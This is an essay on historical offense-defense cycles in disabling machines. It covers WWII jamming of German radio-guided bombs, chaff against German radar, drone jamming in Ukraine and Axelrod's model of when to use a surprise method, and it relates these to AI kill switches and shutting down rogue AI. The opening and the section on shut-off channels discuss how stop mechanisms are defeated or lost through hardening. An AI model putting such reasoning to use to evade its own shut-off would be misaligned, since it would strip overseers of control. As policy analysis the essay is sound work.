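# Offense-defense cycles in disabling autonomous systems and what they predict for AI control

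## What it takes to disable a machine that acts on its own

An offense-defense cycle is a repeated exchange between people who want to disable a machine and people who want to keep it working. One side finds a method, such as jamming the machine's radio. The other side changes the machine so that the method works less well, and the first side looks for another. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) quotes the analyst Thomas Withington on this pattern, "Any advantage you get is temporary." Armies have gone through such exchanges since 1943, when Allied forces began to jam the radio signals that steered German guided bombs, and they are going through them now with drones in Ukraine.

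Governments have begun to plan for stopping artificial intelligence too. In July 2026 two US congressmen introduced a bill that would let the federal government shut down rogue AI models, meaning those acting outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend, in an emergency (Scroxton, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, 2026). Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point to several more American proposals, some of which would authorise officials to order a shutdown (*AI Kill Switches*, 2026). The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). Frazier objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026). There is also a technical question of whether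 methods of stopping AI systems will last if every method of disabling machines has provoked hardening, meaning changes that leave the machine less affected. The military record may help to answer it.

### The loop and the places where it breaks

A machine that acts on its own runs through a loop, which *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) divides into sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors gather data about the surroundings, software interprets the data and selects an action, and motors, wings or weapons carry it out. In a purely digital system, the action may be just a command to another computer.

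The part of a machine that decides what it does can be very simple. A landmine follows a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two values. A long-range air-to-air missile compares possible routes to its target and takes the quickest and most efficient. Both need power and hardware. Many machines also have a control link, through which a person sends commands and receives data. The parts may all be in one machine or, as SIPRI notes, spread across a network of machines.

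An opponent can disable such a machine without destroying it. Breaking the loop at one point may be enough, and the control link is often the easiest point to reach. A jammer transmits radio interference that drowns out the operator's commands. The machine then follows its fail-safe behaviour, which is its programmed response to a lost link. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret told Laichter and Moroziuk that some Russian drones fly on when they lose the signal, while others turn back to the last place where they had it. The officer's unit exploits the second response by jamming until the drone turns round, stopping until it comes forward again, and repeating this until the fuel runs out.

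A drone on a preset route may need no commands, but it still has to determine its position. One antenna in Kyiv's defences interferes with drones' navigation signals, which makes it harder for them to reach their targets. Aircraft crews deceive radar by releasing clouds of metal strips that reflect its energy and look like a large target. Systems that rely on cameras can be deceived too. SIPRI recounts an experiment from the early years of modern image recognition in which researchers altered a picture of a lion, invisibly to the human eye, and the software labelled it a library.

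The remaining points of attack lie deeper in the machine or in what it depends on. Brookings' *AI in the aether* lists disabling equipment with directed energy as one function of electronic warfare, for instance with a microwave beam strong enough to upset or burn out the electronics. Software can fail on an input its designers did not foresee. Secret's unit for a time used spoofing, which means sending a fake signal that the receiver accepts as real. The unit ordered Russian drones to reconnect to their operator, and the drones dropped the true connection, found no new one and fell to the ground.

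Cutting a data centre off from the grid is an obvious but not fully dependable way to stop an AI system running there. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The network is another target. Feldgoise and colleagues describe how a provider can block a single internet address or, more bluntly, sever the connections between many. The computers behind the block may keep calculating, but their output no longer reaches anything outside.

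Few machines can be attacked at all seven points. A landmine has no link, navigation signal or network, so a jammer has nothing to disrupt. For the same reason, the army that laid it cannot switch it off remotely.

### Disruption and shut-off

Disruption means that someone other than a machine's owner or operator disables it from outside. Shut-off means that the owner, operator or supplier stops it through a channel meant for that purpose. Both may use the same channel. If a machine has a receiver for stop commands, anyone who can imitate the command can stop the machine, but an owner who removes the receiver to keep opponents out also loses the means of stopping it.

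A range safety officer can destroy a test missile in flight if it strays off course. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that nuclear-armed missiles had no such device, even though a mistaken launch of one would be far worse. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, trace this deliberate omission to the Strategic Air Command, the US Air Force organisation then in charge of the missiles, which feared that the Soviet Union might learn to detonate them all in midflight. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, argued that a recall mechanism would let someone with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon.

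Shut-off channels have caused trouble on test ranges even with no enemy involved. NASA's *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* describes the systems then in common use as "secure, but not encrypted". The simpler one responded to three tones in a set sequence. Inadvertent terminations caused the loss of a Global Hawk reconnaissance drone in March 1999 and a Strategic Target System, a rocket used in missile tests, in November 2001. NASA lists both events among the reasons for developing an encrypted replacement.

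The natural way to restrict the channel to the owner is to require encryption or some other proof of who is sending. Frankel worked out a version for nuclear missiles. Each missile would carry a random 32-bit number, and only a control centre would hold the matching copy. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so if the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing correctly. Because the numbers are random, intercepting one would not help an enemy guess another.

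The codes could still be stolen. Frankel proposed splitting each code between several centres, but conceded that no general principle reduces the probability of espionage to zero. He quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Allen and Levin think modern cryptography has answered the old objection, but American missiles still cannot be recalled. The chance of an enemy guessing a code was probably never the main obstacle, because an owner who fears losing the whole arsenal to a stolen code may prefer a machine that nobody can stop.

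An opponent who cannot forge an encrypted stop command can still jam it. *EP for Communications*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, explains that encryption hides a message's meaning but does not protect the radio signal that carries it. The designer therefore has to choose what the machine does when it receives nothing. If it stops, an opponent can stop it by jamming, but if it carries on, its owner cannot stop it until the jamming ends.

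### How strong a jammer has to be

How easily an opponent can jam a signal depends on power and distance. The key measure is the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the power of the interference divided by the power of the wanted signal, both measured at the receiver. As the textbook *EW 102* notes, only a receiver can be jammed, so a jammer close to a drone may block the operator's commands while the drone's video still reaches the operator, whose receiver is kilometres from the jammer.

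In free space, with nothing to reflect or absorb the wave, received power falls with the square of the distance. *Objective 3.10*, a lesson from an electrical engineering course, writes out the received power for the transmitter and for the jammer and divides one by the other. The wavelength and the receiver's antenna occur in both expressions and cancel. If the transmitter and the jammer also have equal antennas and use the same bandwidth, this remains:

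jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (distance to transmitter ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose an operator controls a drone with a 1-watt transmitter from 5 kilometres away, and a 10-watt jammer is 500 metres from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power and is ten times nearer, so its signal at the drone is 10 × 10², or 1,000, times stronger than the operator's. Most of that advantage comes from being closer. To match the jammer's signal without more power, the operator would have to come within about 160 metres of the drone.

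Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, 100 is 20 and 1,000 is 30, while a doubling adds about 3. Decibels turn multiplication into addition, so the jammer in the example gets 10 decibels from its power and 20 from its position, for a total of 30. At zero, the two signals are equally strong. Below zero, the wanted signal is stronger and jamming usually fails (Warrington, 2022, *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*).

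Jamming can fail even when it is stronger than the signal, because receivers differ in how much interference they tolerate. In one exercise in *Objective 3.10*, an aircraft tries to jam the radio of a missile site whose receiver tolerates interference almost 17 times as strong as the signal. From 75 kilometres the jamming is about 15 times as strong and the radio still works, but from 50 kilometres it is 34 times as strong and the link fails.

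The free-space formula also overestimates the signal from distant transmitters near the ground, where reflections make a signal weaken faster with distance. Warrington uses a formula in which the loss grows with the fourth power of distance. If that held for both paths in the drone example, with all antennas at the same height, the jammer's advantage would be 50 decibels instead of 30.

### What spreading the signal buys

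The owner of the jammed drone can spread its signal over a much wider band than the data need, since a thousandfold increase in transmitter power is rarely practical. In the direct-sequence method, the transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a fast code of many short pulses, called chips, and the receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same code. This gathers the wanted signal back into a narrow band. The interference does not match the code, so the multiplication spreads it across the wide band, and a filter removes most of it. Frequency hopping provides a similar benefit by moving the signal rapidly between channels. A jammer that cannot follow the hops has to divide its power among all the channels.

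The improvement is the processing gain, which *EW 102* equates with the transmission bandwidth divided by the information bandwidth. A code with 100 chips per bit spreads the signal a hundredfold and gives 20 decibels of gain. USAFA's *Spread-Spectrum Playground*, a demonstration for the same academy course, gives the rule that a link works if the jamming-to-signal ratio minus the processing gain is below what the receiver can tolerate. For the drone, the gain reduces the ratio from 30 decibels to 10, so the interference is still ten times as strong as the signal. The hardening still helps, because the operator's signal can now match the interference from about 1.6 kilometres away instead of 160 metres.

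USAFA puts typical processing gains between 10 and 60 decibels, so a designer could go further, but every additional 10 decibels requires ten times the bandwidth or a tenth of the data rate. A 50-megahertz band gives a video stream of 5 megabits per second a gain of only about 10 decibels, but gives a 50-kilobit-per-second link about 30. The lower rate matches the limit set for CODE, a US military research programme for drones that work together under jamming. The defence reporter Kelsey Atherton wrote in 2018 that its developers had to assume the drones could send no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. That is enough for a low-resolution snapshot every other second but far too little for piloting, so the person supervises and the machine makes the decisions in between. Brookings similarly expects that more effective jamming of remote control will increase the technical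 pressure for weapons that don't need remote control.

### Comparing one cycle with another

A full cycle consists of a countermeasure, hardening against it, and a new countermeasure against the hardened machine. The new countermeasure may be a stronger form of the first. If the drone's owner raises the processing gain to 40 decibels, leaving the jammer 10 decibels short, its crew can make up the difference by moving from 500 metres away to about 160. Or the opponent may attack the navigation signal or the electronics instead of the link. Three measurements allow comparisons between cycles that involve very different machines.

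A method's effect at first use is how much the machine's performance fell before its makers adapted, for example the share of bombs that missed or drones that failed to arrive. Later figures reflect both the strength of the method and how well the makers responded to it.

The time to counter is the time from the first use of a countermeasure until the fielding of hardening that restores most of what was lost. Laboratory prototypes and fixes that reach only a handful of machines do not count. If no such hardening has been fielded yet, the time elapsed so far is a minimum.

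The change in controllability is how much easier or harder it becomes for the people responsible for the machine to stop or redirect it after hardening. Hardening can do either. Encrypting a termination system keeps outsiders from triggering it but still lets the range officer do so, and a spread-spectrum signal carries the owner's stop command through interference that would have blocked it. Removing the link defeats jamming just as surely, but leaves the owner no way to send the command.

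## Jamming German radio-guided bombs, 1943–1944

In the summer of 1943 the German air force (Luftwaffe) began attacking Allied ships with two bombs that an airman could steer after release. The Fritz X was an unpowered armour-piercing bomb of about 1,400 kilograms, intended for use against battleships and cruisers, and bombers dropped it from around 20,000 feet. *General Instructions for Guided Missile Countermeasure Systems* (Lutz, 1944), a US Naval Research Laboratory manual for jammer crews, gives its steering range as about 500 metres forward or back and 300 metres to either side. The Henschel Hs 293 looked like a small aeroplane and was intended for use against merchant ships and light warships. A bomber released it 6 to 8 kilometres from the target, a rocket accelerated it for the first 10 to 15 seconds, and it glided the rest of the way.

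Both bombs used the same control link, Kehl-Strassburg, named after the transmitter in the aircraft (Kehl) and the receiver in the bomb (Strassburg). The aimer watched a flare in the bomb's tail and used a small joystick to keep it in line with the ship. The link had 18 channels between 48 and 50 megahertz (Price, 1985, *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*), so several aimers could steer bombs at once. The commands were audio tones. According to the US Navy magazine C.I.C. (1945), the transmitter switched between tones of 1,000 and 1,500 cycles per second about ten times a second, and the bomb turned left or right depending on which tone dominated. A second pair, at 8,000 and 12,000 cycles, steered it up or down.

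This code did not authenticate the sender, so another transmitter with the right channel and tones could also steer the bomb. The designers gave the bomb an antenna that favoured signals from above, where the bomber was, over signals from ships. But the bomber's transmitter produced less than 30 watts, and the bomb moved away from it and towards the ship throughout its flight, which steadily raised the jamming-to-signal ratio for a jammer on the ship. The bomber also had to fly straight and level until impact (Cox, 2018, *Fritz X*), which made it an easy target for fighters.

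### Three months to find the frequency

The Luftwaffe first used guided bombs in July 1943 against ports in Sicily, with so little success that the Allies did not notice the bombs were being steered. It first used the Hs 293 on 25 August in the Bay of Biscay, and two days later an Hs 293 sank the British sloop Egret. The Week's *The Nazi smart bomb that inspired China's most dangerous weapon* reports that Egret was carrying equipment for identifying the control frequencies. On 9 September two Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship Roma on its way to surrender to the Allies, killing 1,393 people. Over the following week, Fritz X bombs crippled the British battleship Warspite and the cruisers Savannah and Uganda off Salerno, in southern Italy, where Allied troops were landing.

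The Allies' first jammers worked in the wrong band because prisoners' reports had suggested that the bombs were controlled at a frequency near 20 megahertz. C.I.C. later reported that this jamming "seemed to improve morale without affecting the accuracy of the missiles". Sailors also bought electric razors because of a rumour that these would jam the bombs, but the razors were almost certainly useless, according to Naval Gazing's *German Guided Bombs Part 4*.

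The US Navy sent two destroyer escorts, Frederick C. Davis and Herbert C. Jones, to the Mediterranean in October. Their jammers covered only 10 to 35 megahertz, but their receivers covered 15 kilohertz to 3,000 megahertz. On 6 November, off the Algerian coast, their operators logged signals between 48 and 50 megahertz at the moments when observers saw bombs being launched. The crews then rebuilt the jammers for that band.

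Operators used the jammers on 26 November 1943, when German bombers attacked a convoy for two hours. They heard about 20 control signals, and sailors on deck were sure that several bombs went out of control when the jamming began. But the operators could not jam every channel at once, and an Hs 293 glide bomb sank the troopship Rohna, killing more than 1,100 people. During the attack, the crew of the destroyer escort Jones delayed jamming long enough to record one control signal, which the laboratories needed to design better jamming.

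The Allies learned the rest from captured equipment. In late September two Hs 293s had failed to explode in the harbour of Ajaccio, Corsica, and the Allies recovered vital components from the shallow water. A tuning stage found at Foggia, Italy, accepted 47.5 to 50 megahertz. By February 1944 the Allies had an intact receiver.

### From blocking the signal to imitating it

Davis and Jones each received a one-kilowatt jammer, more than 30 times as powerful as the German transmitter, shortly before Allied troops landed at Anzio in January 1944. The jammers were still hard to operate. A bomb usually flew for less than a minute, so operators trained to find and jam its signal within 15 seconds. The jammer paused briefly at regular intervals so that the operator could see the German signal beside the jammer's own on a screen and tune the jammer to match. If several bombs arrived together, the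 operator could spread noise over half a megahertz, but this left less power for each channel.

The British found a way to avoid the search. The bomb's receiver converted whichever channel it was tuned to into a fixed lower frequency, about 3 megahertz, and amplified that. Two powerful transmitters whose frequencies differed by exactly that amount would create a signal at that frequency inside the receiver, blocking it on every channel. The British figure for the internal frequency proved correct, although Lutz thought the Allies did not yet know it accurately enough for the method to work.

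Lutz preferred false commands to blocking. A blocked bomb may come back under control as soon as the jamming stops, but even a short burst of false commands can push it so far off course that the aimer has trouble bringing it back. In April 1944 the Naval Research Laboratory ordered a new high-power jammer, and the Airborne Instruments Laboratory delivered a prototype, the MAS, in just over two weeks. It transmitted 250 watts modulated with one of the Germans' own tones. This form of spoofing could make an Hs 293 keep turning right until it hit the sea.

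Jamming ships were no longer scarce by the Normandy landings in June. C.I.C. counted more than 40 there and more than 60 at the August landings in southern France, while Naval Gazing puts the Normandy figure above 100. The Luftwaffe launched few guided bombs at either landing and made its last guided-bomb attack on ships on 19 August. Two days later it disbanded the bomber wings that had carried the bombs (Bogart 1980, *The Luftwaffe Anti-Shipping Missile Threat During WW II*).

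### What the mission count can separate

In *Warriors and Wizards*, Martin Bollinger reconstructed the campaign mission by mission to test whether jamming had defeated the bombs. He counted 903 aircraft sorties carrying about 1,200 guided weapons. The Week reports the following results.

| Stage | Weapons | Chance of a hit or damaging near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Carried by a bomber | about 1,200 | 1 in 24 |
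| Launched | about 700 | 1 in 14 |
| Responded to steering | about 470 | 1 in 9 |
| Hit or did damage by a near miss | at most 51 | |

Almost a third of the weapons were never fired, because the bomber turned back or fighters intercepted it. (The totals do not quite match, since 1,200 less a third is about 800, not 700.) The Luftwaffe lost 112 bombers before they could launch their weapons and another 21 on the way home. These losses were about 15 per cent of sorties, which gave a pilot a 20 per cent chance of surviving ten missions.

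Jamming could only affect bombs that had already been released. Bollinger told War is Boring, in an article republished by The Week, that fighter cover was "by far the most important factor". Price reached a similar judgement about the autumn of 1943, when the improvised jammers were at best a last defence for ships already under attack.

A rough calculation somewhat strengthens the case for jamming. If the 500 or so unlaunched weapons had been launched and had hit as often as the others, they would have added about 36 hits. If the 470 that responded had matched the 50 per cent hit rate of German trials, they would have scored about 235 hits instead of 51. So most of the shortfall came after launch, when jamming could have an effect.

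Factors other than jamming could also have reduced the bombs' accuracy in combat. Allied fighters forced the Germans to attack at dusk or at night, which by itself made the bombs measurably less accurate. Smoke hid the ships, and gunfire distracted the aimers. Bollinger thinks it was almost impossible to hit a ship moving faster than 20 knots and shooting back, and suspects that reflections of the control signal from the sea also disturbed the steering. Trials presumably involved few of these difficulties.

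Paul Balke, a German flight engineer, told Price about an attack off Anzio on the evening of 16 February 1944. Nine bombers set out together but scattered when they saw Allied fighters, and had to reach the target separately. Balke's aimer steered the first bomb into a ship. Tracer fire and smoke then hid the flare on the second, which almost certainly fell into the sea. An observer on a jamming ship could easily have credited that miss to the jammer.

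Lutz had warned of this mistake. So many Hs 293s were defective that an observer could see one fall out of control and assume that someone had jammed it. As of March 1944, nobody had adequately matched the start of jamming to changes in a bomb's flight. Bollinger's categories have the same problem, because a bomb jammed from release might never respond to its aimer and would then look like a malfunction.

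Hit rates before and after jamming are hard to compare because the starting figure is doubtful. C.I.C. estimated during the war that nearly half the bombs launched around Salerno hit or did damage by near misses. The Week reports more than 100 launched and about a dozen ships sunk or badly damaged, which is closer to one in eight. C.I.C. also reported a sharply lower hit rate at Anzio, but Bollinger found that an Hs 293 that responded to steering was about as likely to hit there as at Salerno, and that the clear decline came after April 1944.

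The later successes are hard to interpret because the numbers are small. Off southern France, one of about 20 bombs hit a ship. If each bomb had still had a one-in-eight chance of hitting, the probability of at most one hit would have been about 27 per cent. C.I.C. noted that from the spring of 1944 no guided bomb hit a ship in a Mediterranean convoy escorted by jamming ships, but those convoys also had strong fighter cover.

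The Allies used every defense they had, rather than leaving some ships without jamming under otherwise similar conditions, so the effect of jamming can't be isolated. Bogart lists fighter interception, smoke screens and heavier anti-aircraft fire alongside the jammers at Anzio, and the Allies also bombed the airfield at Bergamo that some of the attackers flew from. Jamming probably did reduce accuracy from the spring of 1944, when the equipment was better and more ships carried it. But a force losing 15 per cent of its aircraft on each mission could not have continued for long even with perfect radio control.

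### German answers that came too late

The Germans' quickest response was to change channels, which the aimer's equipment already allowed. The jammer's operator then had to search again, but only within the same 2-megahertz band. Leaving that band would have required extensive changes to the receiver in every bomb. Lutz mentioned signals as low as 43 megahertz, but C.I.C. wrote after the war that there was no evidence that the Germans had used other frequencies.

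Lutz also suspected that German crews were switching on spare transmitters to hide the real ones, because Allied operators were hearing many more signals than there were visible bombs. If so, this was the only new German response to jamming that reached combat, but the suspicion rests on what the operators heard, not on German records.

Historians disagree about how hard the Germans tried to counter the jamming. Cox writes that they quickly took steps to defeat the jammers. The Week, drawing on Bollinger, reports that they never really addressed the possibility of jamming against these bombs, although they did respond to the jamming of their radars. They may not have known how much jamming they faced. Fighters defending Ajaccio in September had shot down the only German aircraft equipped to listen for it. About a third of launched bombs failed anyway, so an aimer who lost control had good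 reason to blame a faulty bomb.

Henschel designed a version, the Hs 293B, that no radio jammer could affect. It received its commands through a pair of thin wires, which unwound from reels on the bomber and the bomb to a distance of up to 12 kilometres. Technicians could convert the radio equipment by replacing the transmitter with an audio amplifier and the radio receiver with an audio receiver. The cable-guided drones that appeared in Ukraine eighty years later work on the same principle, but with glass fibre instead of wire. The Hs 293B never went into production or reached combat. It would not have solved the Germans' larger problem, which was that the bomber had to stay near the target and hold its course while fighters attacked it.

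The Hs 293D carried a television camera, so the aimer could steer by a picture from the bomb instead of watching its flare. Henschel built and tested about 70, but the Luftwaffe used none in combat. Both the picture and the commands travelled by radio, so the bomb was still vulnerable to jamming.

Nearly nine months passed between the first jamming on the right frequency and the last attack on ships, and no jam-resistant version of the bombs entered service in that time. The time to counter was therefore at least that long, but this is weak evidence that jamming is hard to counter, because the Luftwaffe was running out of bombers to carry any version.

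The wire would have let the aimer control the bomb without letting anyone else interfere with the signal. German engineers also tested a design that needed no aimer after release. AirVectors' *Smart Munitions of World War 2* describes the BV 246, a glide bomb with a seeker that homed in on Allied radar transmissions. Of the ten they tested, two were extremely accurate and eight failed, and the war ended before the Germans could field it. The bomb had no command link to jam or imitate, so the defenders would have had to mislead the seeker, for instance by switching off the radar. The crew that dropped the bomb would also have had no way to call it off.

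## Chaff against German radar, and when to reveal a countermeasure

On the night of 24 July 1943, a month before German airmen first attacked ships with the Hs 293, British bomber crews on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of metallised paper strips. The strips filled German radar screens with false echoes and disrupted the entire air defence. The British called the strips Window, and armed forces now call them chaff. Britain could have used them more than a year earlier, but its commanders feared that German bombers would drop the same strips over England.

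German night fighters had crews, but they depended on ground controllers much as a guided bomb depends on its aimer. In the Himmelbett system, a controller tracked one bomber and one fighter by radar and steered the fighter by radio until its crew could find the bomber with their own radar. Window interfered with both the ground radar and the fighter's radar.

### How a strip makes an echo

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. When a pulse hits a metal strip about half as long as the radio wavelength, it drives a current back and forth along the strip, and the strip re-radiates much of the energy. A cloud of strips can return as strong an echo as an aircraft, and it sinks slowly because the strips are light.

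A chaff strip should be about half as long as the radar's wavelength. The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) gives the rule that frequency times wavelength equals the speed of light, so the wavelength in metres is about 300 divided by the frequency in megahertz. The Würzburg, a ground radar that directed guns and fighters, worked at about 560 megahertz, which gives a wavelength of 54 centimetres and a strip of 27. The Lichtenstein radar in the fighters worked at about 490 megahertz, which gives a wavelength of 61 centimetres and a strip of about 31. Strips of roughly 30 centimetres could therefore confuse both radars, but they would reflect little energy from a radar with a much longer wavelength.

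### Sixteen months in reserve

The British chiefs of staff approved Window, strips of chaff dropped to confuse radar, in April 1942. They withdrew their permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would affect the radar in night fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns. They worried that German bombers could use the same strips against British night fighters, according to the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961). German engineers had also tested chaff, under the name Düppel, and their leaders kept it secret for the same reason.

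The secret was poorly kept. Airmen gossiped about Window, and the Daily Mirror printed a cartoon inspired by it. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 a British intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. The scientist Sir Henry Tizard thought this completed the case for using Window at once. The head of Fighter Command still feared for the night fighters, however, and a meeting in November postponed the decision again.

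By the spring of 1943 the German bomber force was small and the British one was losing many aircraft to night fighters. The Air Staff estimated that Window would prevent 35 per cent of the losses to enemy action, though Webster and Frankland point out that this assumed fighters and guns would achieve nothing without radar. Even so, Britain had much more to gain from Window than Germany did. Sir Charles Portal, the chief of the Air Staff, calculated that between April and mid-July it might have saved 230 British bombers, while German use of it might have saved 16 German ones.

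A conference in April 1943 learned that factories were making too few strips, and in the wrong size, but still recommended starting to use them on 1 May. An automatic launcher was another eighteen months away, so a crew member would have to throw the bundles out by hand. The chiefs then postponed the start until after the invasion of Sicily. Churchill took responsibility for the decision to use the strips on 15 July. The feared retaliation amounted to little, because the Germans never made much effective use of their own strips.

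### Losses from Hamburg to Nuremberg

Each of the 791 bombers sent to Hamburg on 24 July dropped one bundle of chaff a minute as it approached and left the city. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly. History Learning Site quotes two German radio messages, "The enemy are reproducing themselves" and "I cannot control you." Twelve bombers failed to return. The table uses Webster and Frankland's figures.

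| Raids | Bombers lost, per cent |
|---|---|
| Last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window | 6.1 |
| Hamburg, 24 July 1943 | 1.5 |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 2.2 |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 3.5 |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 4.0 |
| Berlin, November | 4.0 |
| Berlin, December | 4.8 |
| Berlin, January 1944 | 6.1 |
| Leipzig, 19 February | 9.5 |
| Nuremberg, 30 March | 11.9 |

Staff calculated at the time that Window had saved 78 aircraft on the first night. But at the earlier loss rate of 6.1 per cent, the force would have lost about 48 aircraft, so on that basis Window saved about 36.

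The Germans recognised what was happening on the second night, during a raid on Essen. By 27 July their controllers had stopped directing fighters to single bombers and were broadcasting a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream. Single-engined fighters hunted by eye over the burning target, a tactic called Wild Boar, and some crews trained in the old system joined them. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, quotes a radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin that August: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." The crew still disliked the new method because they were used to working alone.

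In another tactic, Tame Boar, controllers guided fighters into the bomber stream on its way to or from the target. A fighter flying along with the bombers had less trouble from the strips. German technicians also modified the Würzburg to reduce the effect of Window. One modification used the change in echo frequency caused by a bomber's motion to distinguish it from the strips, which soon drift with the wind.

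The freer tactics also had a weakness, because when one controller directed almost every fighter, a single mistake or false message could mislead them all. On 17 November 1943 German speakers in England broadcast false orders that led most of the night fighters to land, and only one of the 83 bombers sent to Ludwigshafen failed to return. On a raid early in 1944, a few fast Mosquito bombers drew most of the fighters to Berlin while the main force attacked Stettin. Some pilots saw that attack begin and flew there against orders. The British found it harder to deceive crews who decided for themselves, but German controllers also had more trouble directing them.

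The German technical answer was a new airborne radar, the SN-2, which reached the squadrons in numbers during the winter of 1943–1944. It worked at around 90 megahertz, a wavelength of about 3.3 metres, so a chaff strip had to be about 1.7 metres long to match it. The longer wavelength required bigger aerials. The British learned the details in July 1944, when a German crew landed an SN-2 fighter in England by mistake. The British then dropped longer strips and also had a jammer, Piperack, to use against the radar.

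### What else moved the loss rate

Losses usually rose when bombers returned repeatedly to one city, because the defenders could concentrate there. In the first three of five raids on Essen earlier in 1943, before Window, the loss rate rose from 3.2 to 5 and then 6 per cent. Some of the rise over Hamburg might therefore have happened even if the Germans had not adapted to Window.

The Mosquitoes provide a rough comparison group because they flew too widely scattered to benefit from Window. Their losses rose between the spring campaign against the Ruhr and the campaign of July to November, while those of the main force fell from 4.7 to 4.1 per cent. Webster and Frankland take this as evidence that Window was still helping, although only 13 Mosquitoes went missing in the later campaign and their missions differed from those of the heavy bombers.

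Heavy bombers also seem to have been in danger outside the cloud of strips. On the Kassel raid of 22 October, the whole force lost 7.6 per cent, while the Canadian group lost 11.2 per cent. The Government of Canada's history suggests that bad weather had pushed many of the Canadian crews off course and out of Window's protection.

R. V. Jones, who ran the RAF's scientific intelligence, argued that the length of a raid mattered too, because German controllers often guessed wrong at first and a short raid could be over before they recovered. Three small raids in early October lost between 0.8 and 2.7 per cent of their aircraft, while raids by 500 aircraft or more on one target lost about 5 per cent on average. Weather and distance also varied from raid to raid, so they could also explain the difference.

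The losses at Nuremberg are a poor measure of how well the Germans had countered Window. The planners sent 795 bombers along a straight leg of nearly 250 miles, close to two beacons where night fighters assembled, without extensive diversions. The moon was half full, the expected cloud was mostly missing, and the bombers left condensation trails. The Germans shot down most of the 95 aircraft that failed to return. Four nights earlier, a force of 705 bombers had attacked Essen and lost nine, about 1.3 per cent. Both sides had nearly the same equipment on the two nights, so most of the ninefold difference in loss rates must have come from other causes.

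The monthly averages are a better guide to how long the Germans took to counter Window. By December the loss rate over Berlin had reached that of the Ruhr campaign before Window, and in January it was well above it. By this measure, the Germans took about five months. The comparison is imperfect, because Berlin was a longer flight, and earlier, less sustained attacks on it had loss rates about twice the winter average of 5.4 per cent. Window and the tactics built around it probably kept saving aircraft after the Germans had recovered.

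### The value of waiting

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) used one model for decisions like the one about Window. Double agents, broken codes and new weapons can all surprise an opponent, but using one risks revealing it, so its owner has to judge whether the present occasion is important enough to justify the risk. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) later applied the model to methods of breaking into computer systems.

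Their model has three main quantities:

- Stakes are how much the owner would gain by using the method in the present situation. The owner knows the current stakes and how often high or low stakes occur, but not when.
- Persistence is the probability that the method will still work in the next period if the owner does not use it now.
- Stealth is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the owner does use it now.

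Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year. The owner sees the roll and uses the method if it reaches a chosen threshold. Stealth is zero, so the method works only once. A gain next year counts for 0.9 of the same gain now. If p is the chance that a roll reaches the threshold and G is the average of the rolls that do, the value V of holding the method is:

V = p × G + (1 − p) × 0.9 × persistence × V

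The first term is the gain from using the method this year. The second covers the years in which the owner waits, when the method may survive and be worth V again a year later. Solving for V gives:

V = (p × G) ÷ [1 − (1 − p) × 0.9 × persistence]

With a threshold of 4, half the rolls qualify and their average is 5, so p × G is 2.5. If persistence is 0.9, the denominator is 1 − 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.595, and the value is 2.5 ÷ 0.595 = 4.20. With a threshold of 2, five rolls in six qualify and their average is 4, so p × G is 3.33. If persistence is 0.5, the denominator is 1 − 0.167 × 0.45, or 0.925, and the value is 3.60. These are the best results in their columns:

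| Use the method on | Value at persistence 0.9 | Value at persistence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| any roll | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 or more | 3.85 | **3.60** |
| 3 or more | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| 4 or more | **4.20** | 3.23 |
| 5 or more | 3.99 | 2.62 |
| 6 only | 3.08 | 1.60 |

The thresholds follow from the value of keeping a method unused for another year. At persistence 0.9, that value is 0.81 × 4.20, or 3.40, so the owner should pass up an opportunity worth 3 and use the method on one worth 4. At persistence 0.5, it is 0.45 × 3.60, or 1.62, so an opportunity worth 2 is enough.

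Stealth reduces the value of patience, because an owner who can probably use a method again has less reason to save it. Axelrod and Iliev find that the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7, with persistence at 0.8. Rare, very high stakes favour waiting. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold at persistence 0.9 and zero stealth rises from the fourth face to the fifth.

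Axelrod and Iliev give China's halt to rare earth exports in September 2010 as an example of a method used too early. Electronics makers need rare earths, and China then supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports. China was demanding the release of a trawler captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in production elsewhere. China might have kept its hold on the market for years if it had not halted exports, and Axelrod and Iliev doubt that the captain's release was worth the loss.

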